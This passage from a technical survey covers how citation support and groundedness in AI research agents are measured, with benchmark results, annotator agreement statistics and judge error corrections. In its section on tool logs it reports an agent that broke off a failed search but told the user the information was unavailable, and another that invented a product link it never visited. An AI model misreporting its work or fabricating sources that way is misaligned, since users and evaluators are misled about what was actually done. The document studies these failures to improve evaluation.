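Their "faithfulness" score measures citation support. Their "groundedness" score measures completeness: it is the share of all extracted claims that have a citation, whether or not the cited page supports them. Multiplying these two scores gives a rough estimate of the share of claims with a supporting citation. Unlike this groundedness score, the one that Chen and colleagues used for research reports also requires support.

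| System | Faithfulness | Groundedness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Grok 3 DeeperSearch | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

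OpenAI's and Google's research agents scored almost the same on faithfulness, but a reader could trace about half of the claims in Gemini's reports to a supporting page, and fewer than a third of those in OpenAI's.

OpenAI's agent nevertheless covered more of what experts wanted in an answer than the other systems did. Xu and colleagues suggest that good answers to open research questions depend on synthesis that no single source can support, which may explain some of the missing citations. However, they instructed their extractor to leave out opinion and speculation, so the uncited claims should mostly have been factual. Seven systems from spring 2025 are also too few to show much about how citation relates to quality.

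Two scoring rules affect these figures. The judge could answer "yes" if the page contained only part of the claim, which raises faithfulness. For example, a page that gives only the enrolment would count as supporting "240 patients took part for 24 weeks". A citation also had to directly follow its claim, which lowers groundedness. If a paragraph has three sentences and one link at the end, only the last sentence counts as cited.

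*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A three-sentence paragraph with one link at the end therefore has three cited sentences, and the linked page must support all of them. This probably matches how readers interpret a closing citation, but it raises completeness and makes support harder to achieve.

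### FACT and models from 2026

*DeepResearch Bench* has 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. One half of its scoring, called RACE, rates the quality of the reports. The other half, FACT, rates the citations. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists each statement that has a link and merges duplicates. It then reads the linked page and decides whether the page supports the statement. FACT reports two numbers:

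> citation accuracy = supported statements ÷ all statements with a link, averaged over tasks
>
> effective citations = average number of supported statements per task

In the first results, from 2025, Gemini's research agent had 111 effective citations per task and 81.4% citation accuracy, while Perplexity's had 31 effective citations and 90.2% accuracy. By these figures, a typical Gemini report had about 25 unsupported citations and a typical Perplexity report had three or four. Gemini's reports thus gave readers more supported citations, but also more errors that they could miss unless they checked every citation.

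FACT ignores statements without a link, so it doesn't measure completeness. A report with five sound citations and 200 uncited claims would have perfect citation accuracy. The benchmark's comparison with human experts covered only RACE, so it doesn't show how often people would agree with FACT's verdicts.

A summary of the version of *DeepResearch Bench* published in 2026 adds an open-source LangChain agent running on GPT-5. The agent had the best report quality of the systems listed, but its citation accuracy was only 32.9%, compared with 78.3% for Gemini's agent. Researchers still use the two metrics, for example in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026).

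The best evidence for models released in 2026 comes from Onweller and colleagues. They drew some of their 130 questions from the same benchmark but scored the citations differently, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives results for six of their 14 models, some of them from late 2025.

| Model | Link works (%) | Page relevant (%) | Claim supported (%) |
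|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |

The judge failed a claim if support was absent or uncertain, and each link had to cover the sentences before it, so these scores don't show that citations have become worse since 2025. Within the study, though, the difference between columns is large, so a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

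More searching seemed to leave claims less well supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained as reliable and relevant as before. They suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine too many. That is plausible, but they tested only two models, both since superseded, and the longer searches may also have led the models to make more detailed claims.

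### A failed citation in Mind2Web 2

FACT counts a bad citation as one error among many, whereas in *Mind2Web 2* a bad citation can cancel the credit for a whole part of the answer. The benchmark has 130 tasks that require long searches, such as choosing furniture from a shop's website. Each task's rubric is a tree whose leaves are checks scored 0 or 1, and a program combines these scores up to the root.

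Some nodes are critical, meaning that their failure also fails the node above. The rule for combining scores is:

> score of a node = 0 if any critical child scores below 1; otherwise the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if it has none

A check on a citation must be critical wherever it is reasonable and practical to expect a link. One example task in the benchmark asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget check is critical, but each piece of furniture is a non-critical node, so an answer can earn partial credit. All the checks under one of those pieces, the wardrobe, are critical.

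Suppose an answer recommends a suitable wardrobe but links to the page for a different one. The judge opens the page, finds no support and scores that leaf 0. The wardrobe node also scores 0, even though the wardrobe meets every requirement. If the other four pieces pass and the total is within budget, the root scores 4/5, so the answer gets 0.8 for partial completion. The task doesn't count as a success, because success requires a score of 1. If the failed citation had been under the budget check instead, the root would have scored 0.

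This is severe, but it makes sense for a shopping list, because a user who follows the link will either buy the wrong wardrobe or have to search for the right one. It would be harsher in a research report, where a reader can still use a correct figure even if its link is bad.

The best system, OpenAI Deep Research, averaged 0.54 for partial completion and fully succeeded on 28% of tasks. On a subset of 30 tasks, people averaged 0.79 for partial completion and fully succeeded on 54%. In a manual review of answers to that subset, 23% of those from OpenAI Deep Research had an invalid link or a source that didn't support the answer, compared with at least 50% for each of the other four systems reviewed.

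The judge appears to be accurate. One person repeated 720 of its checks and disagreed with 35. On review, the person had been wrong in 27 cases and the judge in seven, and the remaining disagreement arose because two sources gave different years. That puts the judge's accuracy at 99%, although the review could not find errors that the person and the judge had both made. Achieving this accuracy took at least 1,000 hours of work on the tasks and trees, which have 50 nodes on average. The trees check only what the task asked for, so an invented remark about the history of the furniture company would probably go undetected.

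### Answers that cite videos

Checking a citation is even harder when the source is a video. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro medical, economic and general questions and collected 11,943 claims that each cited a YouTube video. Three judge models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

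The judges found between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims unsupported, depending on the subject and the judge. GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7%, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected no more than 6.5% in any subject. Most of this gap comes from the "overstated" category, for claims that exaggerate the certainty or scope of what the video conveys. For example, "the drug relieves pain" would be overstated if the speaker said that it might help some patients.

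Overstated claims made up 60% to 66% of GPT-5.2's rejections, but 6% to 9% of Gemini's. On general questions, GPT-5.2 rejected 18.7% of claims. Accepting the overstated ones would reduce that to about 7.4%, close to the other judges' overall rates. A criterion for this kind of answer should therefore state how much exaggeration it allows. Gemini and Grok mostly rejected claims for giving details, such as an exact date or a name, that were not in the evidence. Outright contradictions of the evidence made up a minority of every judge's rejections.

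Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello also compared the judges with two human annotators. The annotators first labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 43 (87.8%). They then labelled further claims separately, giving samples of 102 and 101 claims. The judges agreed with the annotators on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims, depending on the judge and the sample. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to GPT-5.2 being stricter about overstatement.

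The judges probably rejected some claims because they saw only transcripts, which omit charts and demonstrations shown on screen. When Gemini 3 Flash could also see the video, it accepted 62.6% of a sample in which half the claims had originally been judged unsupported. This suggests that about a quarter of the rejected claims in the sample had support that the text did not contain. The test used only one judge, from the same family as the audited system, but it is a good reason to give a grader the same kind of material the model used.

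### Missing, blocked and very long pages

A grader needs a rule for pages it cannot open. Suppose an answer cites ten pages, of which seven support their claims, one doesn't and two won't load. Xu and colleagues exclude unavailable pages, so the answer would score 7/8, or 88%. *Mind2Web 2* counts an inaccessible page as no support, so the same answer would score 7/10, or 70%.

The fairest way to score a dead link depends on why the page won't load. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the link as stale, and otherwise as hallucinated. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of links were dead and 3.5% were classed as hallucinated. For Gemini's, the figures were 18.5% and 13.3%. The archive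 is incomplete, so a missing copy is strong evidence of an invented link but not proof.

Models can correct most dead links if they have a tool that tests links. With such a tool, the share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The replacement pages may still not support the claims.

Blocked pages need different treatment, because many websites refuse automated visitors. In one of the datasets that Rao and colleagues used, between 6.6% and 17.0% of links were blocked this way, mostly by academic publishers. Nearly all the blocked pages in their audit were live. A grader that fails every blocked page would therefore penalise a model for citing journals instead of blogs. For *Mind2Web 2*, people opened blocked pages by hand and saved them for the judge. Where that is too much work, an evaluator can mark the claims "not checked" and report how many there were.

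A paywall can also leave the grader with less text than the model had, and so can a page that loads normally. Four of the seven judge errors in *Mind2Web 2* occurred because the automated copy of the page omitted a collapsed section containing the relevant text.

Software often truncates very long sources before a model reads them. Onweller and colleagues gave their judge only the first 5,000 characters of a page when it checked relevance. If support checks had a similar limit, the judge would fail any claim whose evidence came later in the page.

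Shortening the source text also affects the model that writes the answer. Chaganti had a small model write research briefs from excerpts of papers it had retrieved. When the limit was raised from 400 to 1,500 characters per paper, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58%. A bad citation can therefore mean that the model was given too little of a good source.

### Sources that are wrong

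Like other grounding checks, checking citation support cannot reveal errors in the source itself, and *Mind2Web 2* explicitly assumes that cited pages are truthful. Errors can also spread between websites. If a language model wrote a health website's account of the drug trial and invented a length of 24 weeks, other sites might copy the figure, and an agent could then cite three pages that agree. The extra citations would raise the agent's number of effective citations under FACT if each supported a separate statement, but they would add no independent evidence. A grader has to find where the figure came from, which is difficult when none of the pages names a source.

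A criterion can reduce the risk by limiting which sources count. For claims about the trial's results, it could require the trial report, a registry entry or a regulator's document. This would exclude forums, which may be good evidence of what patients complain about but are poor evidence of how many enrolled. The rule would affect some models more than others. In the study by Rao and colleagues, Reddit accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links but less than 1% of the other models'.

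The criterion should also specify how to grade an answer when its cited sources disagree. *Mind2Web 2* accepts a claim if one cited page supports it, even if another contradicts it. It applied this rule in the case of the conflicting years, where one page gave 2016 and the other 2017. For a medical answer, it would be safer to require the model to mention the disagreement.

Chaganti's results show that an agent can also support its claims while citing the wrong papers. With 400 characters per paper, the model supported 45% of its cited claims when it used papers it had retrieved, about a third of which were not correct sources. When Chaganti supplied only the correct papers, it supported 37%. He therefore also multiplies citation support by the share of the correct papers that the model cites, and by that measure the model did better with the correct papers. The measure requires a list of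 correct sources, which is rarely available for an open question.

### Tool logs

Agents also make claims about their own work, such as "I searched three trial registries and found no other studies". The evidence for such a claim is the tool log, not a web page. The log records each search the agent ran, each page it opened and what came back. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) criticises evaluating only the final report, because this cannot show how an agent searched.

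A grader should compare the claim with both the request and the result in the log. If the agent called three registries but two returned errors, it tried to search three and succeeded with one. *Mind2Web 2* found this kind of failure in an open-source research agent from Hugging Face, which sometimes used its tools incorrectly, stopped early and reported that the information was unavailable. The log showed that the search had not worked, even though the answer looked like an honest admission of failure.

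Logs can also help explain why a link fails a citation check. Operator's log showed that it had opened the right fellowship page, so its error was in copying the address. In another task, the Hugging Face agent invented a link to an Amazon product without ever visiting Amazon.

The log should come from the software that runs the tools, because an agent's own notes are just more claims to check. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* shows that such notes can lose or change citations. Even an accurate log records only what the searches returned and what appeared in the agent's input. Other trials may exist that the search did not return, and the agent may not have used a page that appeared in its input. Outside evaluators often have no log for commercial systems.

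### Saving a copy of the evidence

Saving each cited page when the answer arrives solves several of these problems. For *Mind2Web 2*, a program stored the text and screenshots of every cited page, so a correct answer would not be marked wrong because a price later changed. Two graders can also check the same evidence, and someone who disputes a verdict can see the evidence the judge used.

An evaluator can also restrict the search itself to saved pages. Chaganti used a fixed collection of 1,062 documents with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change. Epoch AI describes a benchmark from the company FutureSearch in which agents search a stored snapshot of the web, so that models tested months apart face the same conditions. Testing on a snapshot is less realistic, because it cannot show whether an agent can find today's price or a newly published trial.

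A copy made after the answer may also differ from what the agent read. The safest method is to save every page as the agent opens it, whether or not it is cited, but this requires access to the agent's tools. The copy must also preserve the evidence in its relevant form, which may be video rather than text. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello released their transcripts but not the videos, because of YouTube's terms. If a video is no longer available, a later grader may be unable to check what was on the screen.

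A saved copy can also contain errors. If the investigators later corrected the enrolment from 240 to 204, the old copy would still show 240. A grader could use that copy to check whether the model reported its source accurately at the time, but not whether the claim is true now. *DeepFact* therefore publishes a reason with each truth label and allows others to challenge and correct it.

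## Where human graders disagree

Researchers usually test an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. But people also mislabel claims, and careful readers disagree about some claims even after discussing them. If a judge disagrees with the human labels on 15% of claims, some of those disagreements may be due to the labellers' errors rather than the judge's.

### Designing the task

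In FACTS Multimodal, the image test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, annotators judge one sentence of an answer at a time. They see the image and the full answer, with the sentence highlighted. They pick one of four labels (entailment, contradiction, neutral or nothing to assess) and explain any inaccuracy in writing. In one example, the sentence says a toy pig has black hooves on its front and back feet. The annotator chose "contradiction" and wrote that the back hooves are pink and the front ones are not visible. The sentence therefore contains one contradicted claim and one unsupported claim, but the label records only the contradiction.

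Highlighting each sentence matters because people seem to judge whole texts more leniently. A summary is usually defined as faithful only if its source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply that rule, using four datasets that have one label per summary. Five open models labelled the sentences. On two datasets, the whole-summary labels correlated better with the average of the sentence labels than with the strict rule, whichever model did the labelling. On the other two, this held for three of the five models. An annotator then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

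Suppose the sentence about patients sleeping better is added to Answer B. Two of its three sentences are sound, so a grader who goes by overall impression might pass it. If graders label each sentence instead, software can apply the strict rule.

HaluEval, one of the two datasets with the clearest result, is weak evidence about human graders. Its hallucinations were generated by prompting a model, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) does not count its labels as human-verified. The other dataset doesn't have this problem, and the annotator confirmed 22 of its 28 flagged sentences.

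Annotators should also work without seeing the judge's verdict. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared people with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. Each grader read a sentence and the passage it cited, then chose full, partial or no support. People who worked from scratch agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time, while those who saw its label first agreed 72% of the time. Anchoring probably explains most of the gap, though some of it may arise because the two groups of labels covered different questions.

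### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two graders independently label 100 claims:

| | Second grader: supported | Second grader: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: supported | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| First grader: unsupported | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 90 claims. However, two people who each called 85% of claims supported at random would still agree on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

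> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. If both graders had called half of the claims unsupported and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from datasets with different error rates are therefore hard to compare. High percentage agreement can also mislead when most claims are sound. In the table, the first grader called 15 claims unsupported, and the second agreed on only 10 of them.

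For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 law and finance tasks. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.589. When models graded the answers, their average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but this doesn't show who was right when they differed.

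These figures cover all the criteria in the rubrics, not just grounding, as do those from *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which models review software design proposals. Two people agreed on 89.6% of 852 rubric judgements there, with a kappa of 0.75, and single judgements by a model agreed with a person's at an average kappa of 0.74. The difference from PRBench shows how much agreement varies between rubrics, even when graders don't have the harder task of checking every claim against a source.

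### Agreement on grounding

Agreement on grounding can be high when the material is easy. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), two annotators independently marked the hallucinated words in each of nearly 18,000 responses, and a third reviewed large differences. The first two agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, but they agreed on only 78.8% of marked passages. About 43% of the responses contained a hallucination. If both annotators flagged that share, 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. Niu and colleagues had made the work easier by choosing questions about daily life and keeping three short passages for each.

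*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) selected summaries on which automated detectors disagreed. Most of its 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection. The paper measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two graders. Alpha was as low as 0 when the annotators first worked alone. After discussion, it was 0.679 for a two-way choice between acceptable and unwanted content. Agreement should be better on ordinary summaries, because these were unusually hard cases, but human labels would be most useful in cases like these, where the detectors disagree.

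### Slips and missing knowledge

Some disagreements result from mistakes. Chen and colleagues had 18 trained annotators compare answers with source texts that averaged 9,300 characters and ran to 94,000. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, two who agreed would be right about 92% of the time with only two possible labels, and more often with the four used in the study. The annotators therefore seem to have made some of the same mistakes, which a majority vote cannot remove. Chen and colleagues suspect that the length of the sources caused these mistakes.

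Human graders also make mistakes on short texts. The passages in the study by Thakur and colleagues were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. As part of an analysis of disagreements, an independent person reassessed 537 pairs of sentences and passages and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.27) than with the first human judge (0.07). Both figures are probably so low because the analysis focused on disagreements. The 2024 SAFE paper reported a similar result for crowd workers, with its automated checker right in most of the sampled disagreements.

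The two findings show that an evaluator shouldn't count every disagreement with a human label as the judge's error. This doesn't make the models reliable in general, because the disagreements leave out cases where the model and the person were both wrong.

Graders also disagree when one of them doesn't know the subject. In a pilot, Bao and colleagues found that many samples depended on European sports terms their annotators didn't know, so they removed those samples. This made the labels more reliable, but the dataset no longer tests such material. In the trial example, a report might use a drug's chemical name and an answer its brand name. A pharmacist would recognise the match, while another careful reader might mark the claim unsupported. But the pharmacist may also be more likely to rely on memory and pass a claim that the report doesn't support.

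### Wrong and ambiguous labels in published datasets

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to separate wrong labels from debatable ones. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Each example pairs a statement with a document and a label for whether the document supports it. Four models checked every example. Where a model disagreed with the label, three further automated checks assessed its reasoning, which left 344 examples for people to read.

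Two annotators reviewed the model's reasoning on each one. They initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so the team rechecked many of the disagreements to rule out slips. The final count was 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the whole collection), 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%) and 68 cases in which the model was wrong.

The true shares are probably higher, because nobody reread the examples on which all four models agreed with the label. The count of 117 wrong labels to 68 model errors overstates how often models are right when they disagree with a label, because the automated checks had kept only cases with convincing reasoning and the annotators read that reasoning before deciding.

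After the corrections, the number of statements labelled as supported rose from 872 to 897, even though the team had removed ambiguous examples, and the number labelled as unsupported fell from 869 to 693. The original annotators had been too strict more often than too lenient, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found for whole summaries. Inattention could explain both patterns, since graders can pass an error by overlooking a sentence in the summary or reject a sound claim by overlooking a passage in the source. The labels in the study by Thakur and colleagues fit the second pattern, as people working from scratch chose "no support" for 35% of pairs and GPT-4o chose it for 18%.

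Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of the checkers. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The ranking excludes the four models that helped Seo and colleagues find the label errors, though models that reason similarly may still have benefited.

Chen and colleagues tested how labelling errors affect the measured accuracy of a language-model judge by adding errors to 15% of their labels. The judge's accuracy was 74.9% against the clean labels. It fell to between 70.7% and 72.4% when the errors came from outvoted annotators, depending on how the researchers chose the errors, and to 66.4% when the errors were random.

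Labels from a language model had the opposite effect. A judge with a few worked examples in its prompt matched 73.8% of the clean labels and 93.0% of the model's labels, presumably because the judge and the labelling model made similar mistakes. Automated labels can therefore greatly overstate a judge's accuracy.

### How much inference to allow

Graders could not have settled the 159 ambiguous examples by paying closer attention. Seo and colleagues sorted these examples by the cause of the ambiguity. The last column of the table shows how each cause could arise in a summary of a slightly more detailed trial report.

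| Kind of ambiguity | Share (%) | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7 | The report gives an investigator's surname and the summary gives a full name |
| Linguistic | 29.6 | The summary says that "few" patients dropped out |
| Knowledge | 20.1 | The summary uses the drug's brand name and the report its chemical name |
| Numerical | 10.1 | The report gives an average age of 61.3 and the summary says 61 |
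| Other | 2.5 | |

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test for such cases. Annotators first decide whether they can understand the statement in context. If they can, they put "According to" and the source in front of it and ask whether the result is true. "According to the trial report, placebo effects are common in pain trials" is false if the report doesn't say so, even though placebo effects are common in such trials. The test helps graders judge whether the source supports a statement separately from whether the statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues report moderate to high agreement among trained annotators.

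The formal definition doesn't fix how much a reader may infer, however. It depends on whether a generic reader would affirm the sentence "with a chosen level of confidence", and somebody has to choose that level. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a system that says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a grader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the statement refers to the cinema versions. Two graders can agree on all of this and still differ on whether the source supports the claim.

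Clear exemptions in the criterion settle some of these questions, but they cannot define every word like "few", so some disagreement will remain.

### Contradicted or not mentioned

Graders can agree that a claim fails and still disagree about why. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. A small judge model then checked claims from a sample of the articles against Wikipedia or other selected websites. One annotator reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30 based on the other sites, with equal numbers of each verdict. The table shows how often the annotator agreed with the judge.

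| Judge's verdict | Wikipedia (%) | Other sites (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| Refuted | 81.8 | 70.0 |
| Insufficient evidence | 93.9 | 90.0 |

Agreement was lowest for the label "refuted". Saeed and Razniewski explain that the judge and the annotator differed most often over whether the evidence contradicted a claim or merely failed to mention it, even though the judge's prompt included a rule, with three worked examples, that failing to mention a claim never refutes it.

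The audit is small, and its figures don't fully reconcile. Agreement on 81.8% of 33 refuted claims means 27 claims, but the annotator labelled only 24 claims "refuted" in total. A rate of 93.3% is also impossible with ten claims. The annotator saw each verdict before responding, which probably raised agreement. The audit is therefore better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of its size.

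Answer A's safety claim is strictly unsupported, but a grader might think that the absence of patients over 75 contradicts it. This disagreement would not affect a score that deducts the same points for unsupported and contradicted claims. It would matter for Harvey's hallucination rate, which counts only claims that a source disproves, and for the main finding of Saeed and Razniewski. They report that 1.2% of GPT-5-mini's claims on subjects that Wikipedia covers were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. Reclassifying just 4% of the unverifiable claims as false would roughly double the error rate.

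### What to do with disputed labels

Evaluators usually resolve disagreements by adjudication. Chen and colleagues started with two annotators per sentence, added two more if those two disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. After annotating a third of the data, they used a statistical model to identify weak annotators, removed several, and had three people label each remaining sample. Bao and colleagues had annotators discuss their differences but encouraged them to keep their original judgments if they were confident.

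Voting and discussion both correct slips, and discussion takes less effort when one grader can point to a passage the other missed. Both work less well on ambiguous claims. A four-to-two vote produces the same final label as a unanimous one, and a discussion may show only who argues better. Evaluators should therefore publish the level of agreement between graders both before and after discussion.

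Graded labels preserve more of the disagreement. Bao and colleagues added the labels "benign", for unsupported content that a reader would accept or welcome, and "questionable", for content that people might reasonably classify either way. Including "questionable" as a third option lowered agreement between annotators (alpha) from 0.679 to 0.58, because they also had to agree on which cases were borderline.

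The extra labels do let users set their own standard. In this deliberately difficult set, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained unwanted content, which placed it fourth of ten models. Including questionable content raised the share to 62%, and also including benign additions raised it to 84%, which placed the model seventh. With a single pass-or-fail label, readers could not have seen how much its rank depended on whether harmless additions counted. Niu and colleagues offer a similar choice more simply, by counting unsupported details as hallucinations but tagging those that may be true, so that users with a looser standard can exclude them from the count.

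The third option is to report the disagreement itself. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority verdict of nine model judgements matched one human reviewer on 92.4% of criteria and the other on 89.7%. On the 763 criteria where the reviewers agreed, it matched them 95.8% of the time. This last figure is the best guide to whether the judge can apply a clear criterion. For the disputed criteria, reporting how many there were makes more sense than scoring the judge against one reviewer's labels.

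For a grounding criterion, it is probably best to have two people label each sentence independently, giving a written reason for every failure, and a third person resolve disagreements caused by mistakes. Claims that remain disputed should stay in the dataset, labelled as disputed. They should not trigger a severe penalty, because an eight-point deduction is hard to justify if half of careful readers would have passed the claim.

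Checking claims by hand takes time and money. Seo and colleagues' review took about four minutes per example. At that speed, one annotator would have needed about 23 hours for the 344 selected examples and about 117 hours for the whole collection. Niu and colleagues paid their annotators $25 an hour. At that speed and pay, having two people each check a report with 100 claims would take more than 13 hours between them and cost about $330. Thakur and colleagues had the budget to check only the first passage cited by each sentence, though systems could cite up to 20.

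## How often automated judges are wrong, and how to correct for it

Checking by hand is expensive, so most evaluators have a judge model give the verdicts and people check a sample of them. From that sample, evaluators can estimate how often the judge errs, in which direction, and what the score would have been without the errors.

### The FACTS judges against 320 human ratings

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025) compared several candidate judges with human raters on 320 answers about documents, and selected two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reports percentages, from which a reader can recover the counts.

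GPT-5, using the second of two prompts, had an accuracy of 71.56%, which means 229 right verdicts and 91 wrong ones. It passed 72.62% of the answers that people considered grounded, and people agreed with 89.27% of its passes. These counts fit all three figures:

| | Judge passed | Judge flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, according to people | 183 | 69 | 252 |
| Ungrounded, according to people | 22 | 46 | 68 |
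| Total | 205 | 115 | 320 |

The check is simple: 183/252 is 72.62%, 183/205 is 89.27%, and (183 + 46)/320 is 71.56%. (The paper prints the ratio of the two classes as 79:19, presumably a slip for 79:21.)

GPT-5 flagged 115 answers as ungrounded, but people agreed on only 46 of them, or 40%. The other 69 flags were false alarms. It also missed 22 of the 68 ungrounded answers, so it caught 68%. The F1 score combines these two percentages:

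> F1 on ungrounded answers = 2 × 46 ÷ (115 + 68) = 50.3%

An accuracy of 72% makes the judge look better than it is, because most of the answers were grounded. A judge that passed every answer would have been right on 252 of 320, or 79%, without catching a single ungrounded answer.

The same reconstruction works for the other judges:

| Judge and prompt | Accuracy (%) | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | False alarms (of 252) | F1 on ungrounded answers (%) |
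|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, second prompt | 71.6 | 46 | 69 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second prompt | 75.9 | 33 | 42 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first prompt | 80.0 | 23 | 19 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5, first prompt | 79.1 | 19 | 18 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o, first prompt | 75.9 | 20 | 29 | 34.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first prompt | 67.8 | 19 | 54 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first prompt | 80.9 | 10 | 3 | 24.7 |

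Of the judges in this table, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate but the worst at finding ungrounded answers. The benchmark's developers avoided relying on accuracy by choosing judges on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the grounded and ungrounded classes. The bottom three models in the table served as judges for the benchmark's first version, and each caught less than a third of the ungrounded answers here.

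The no-contradiction judge in FACTS Multimodal did better. It caught 78.3% of the contradictions that people had marked, and 63.4% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 70.1% on contradictions. Its task is probably easier, since it is given a list of facts written by people and doesn't have to flag claims that are merely unsupported.

### Judges from 2026

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test. It used GPT-6 Sol to judge 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked hallucinated words. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean ones.

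They also tested decision models, which choose from a fixed set of verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text. One from Perplexity erred in the opposite direction, missing 31.5% of the hallucinated answers and flagging 3.2% of the clean ones. It cost less than 1% as much to run. Both judges had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, which is the average of the share of hallucinated answers caught and the share of clean answers passed.

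An evaluator who knew only that the two judges were equally good could choose either one, but they would give very different grounding rates. Human labelers marked 65% of the answers as clean. The published error rates imply that GPT-6 Sol passed about 48% and the Perplexity model about 74%.

These results are better than those of the FACTS judges, but the difference doesn't show how much judges have improved, because RAGTruth uses short passages and answers from older models, whereas the FACTS documents run to 32,000 tokens.

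A smaller study, *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement. GPT-5.4 and three people scored a university chatbot's answers for groundedness, from 0 to 2. The three people all agreed on about 90% of the answers. GPT-5.4 matched their consensus on 28 of 39 answers (kappa 0.40), and on 29 of 39 in a second run with a different version of the chatbot's model. In the first run, its average score was almost the same as theirs (1.67 against 1.63) because its errors largely cancelled out. A judge like this may be good enough for estimating an average but too unreliable for penalising individual answers.

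### Correcting a measured grounding rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the true grounding rate from the measured one. Sensitivity here is the share of grounded answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of ungrounded answers that it flags. Papers that treat hallucination as the positive case swap the two terms. For GPT-5 with the second prompt, sensitivity is 183/252, or 0.7262, and specificity is 46/68, or 0.6765.

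The answers a judge passes include grounded ones that it judged correctly and ungrounded ones that it missed, so:

> measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

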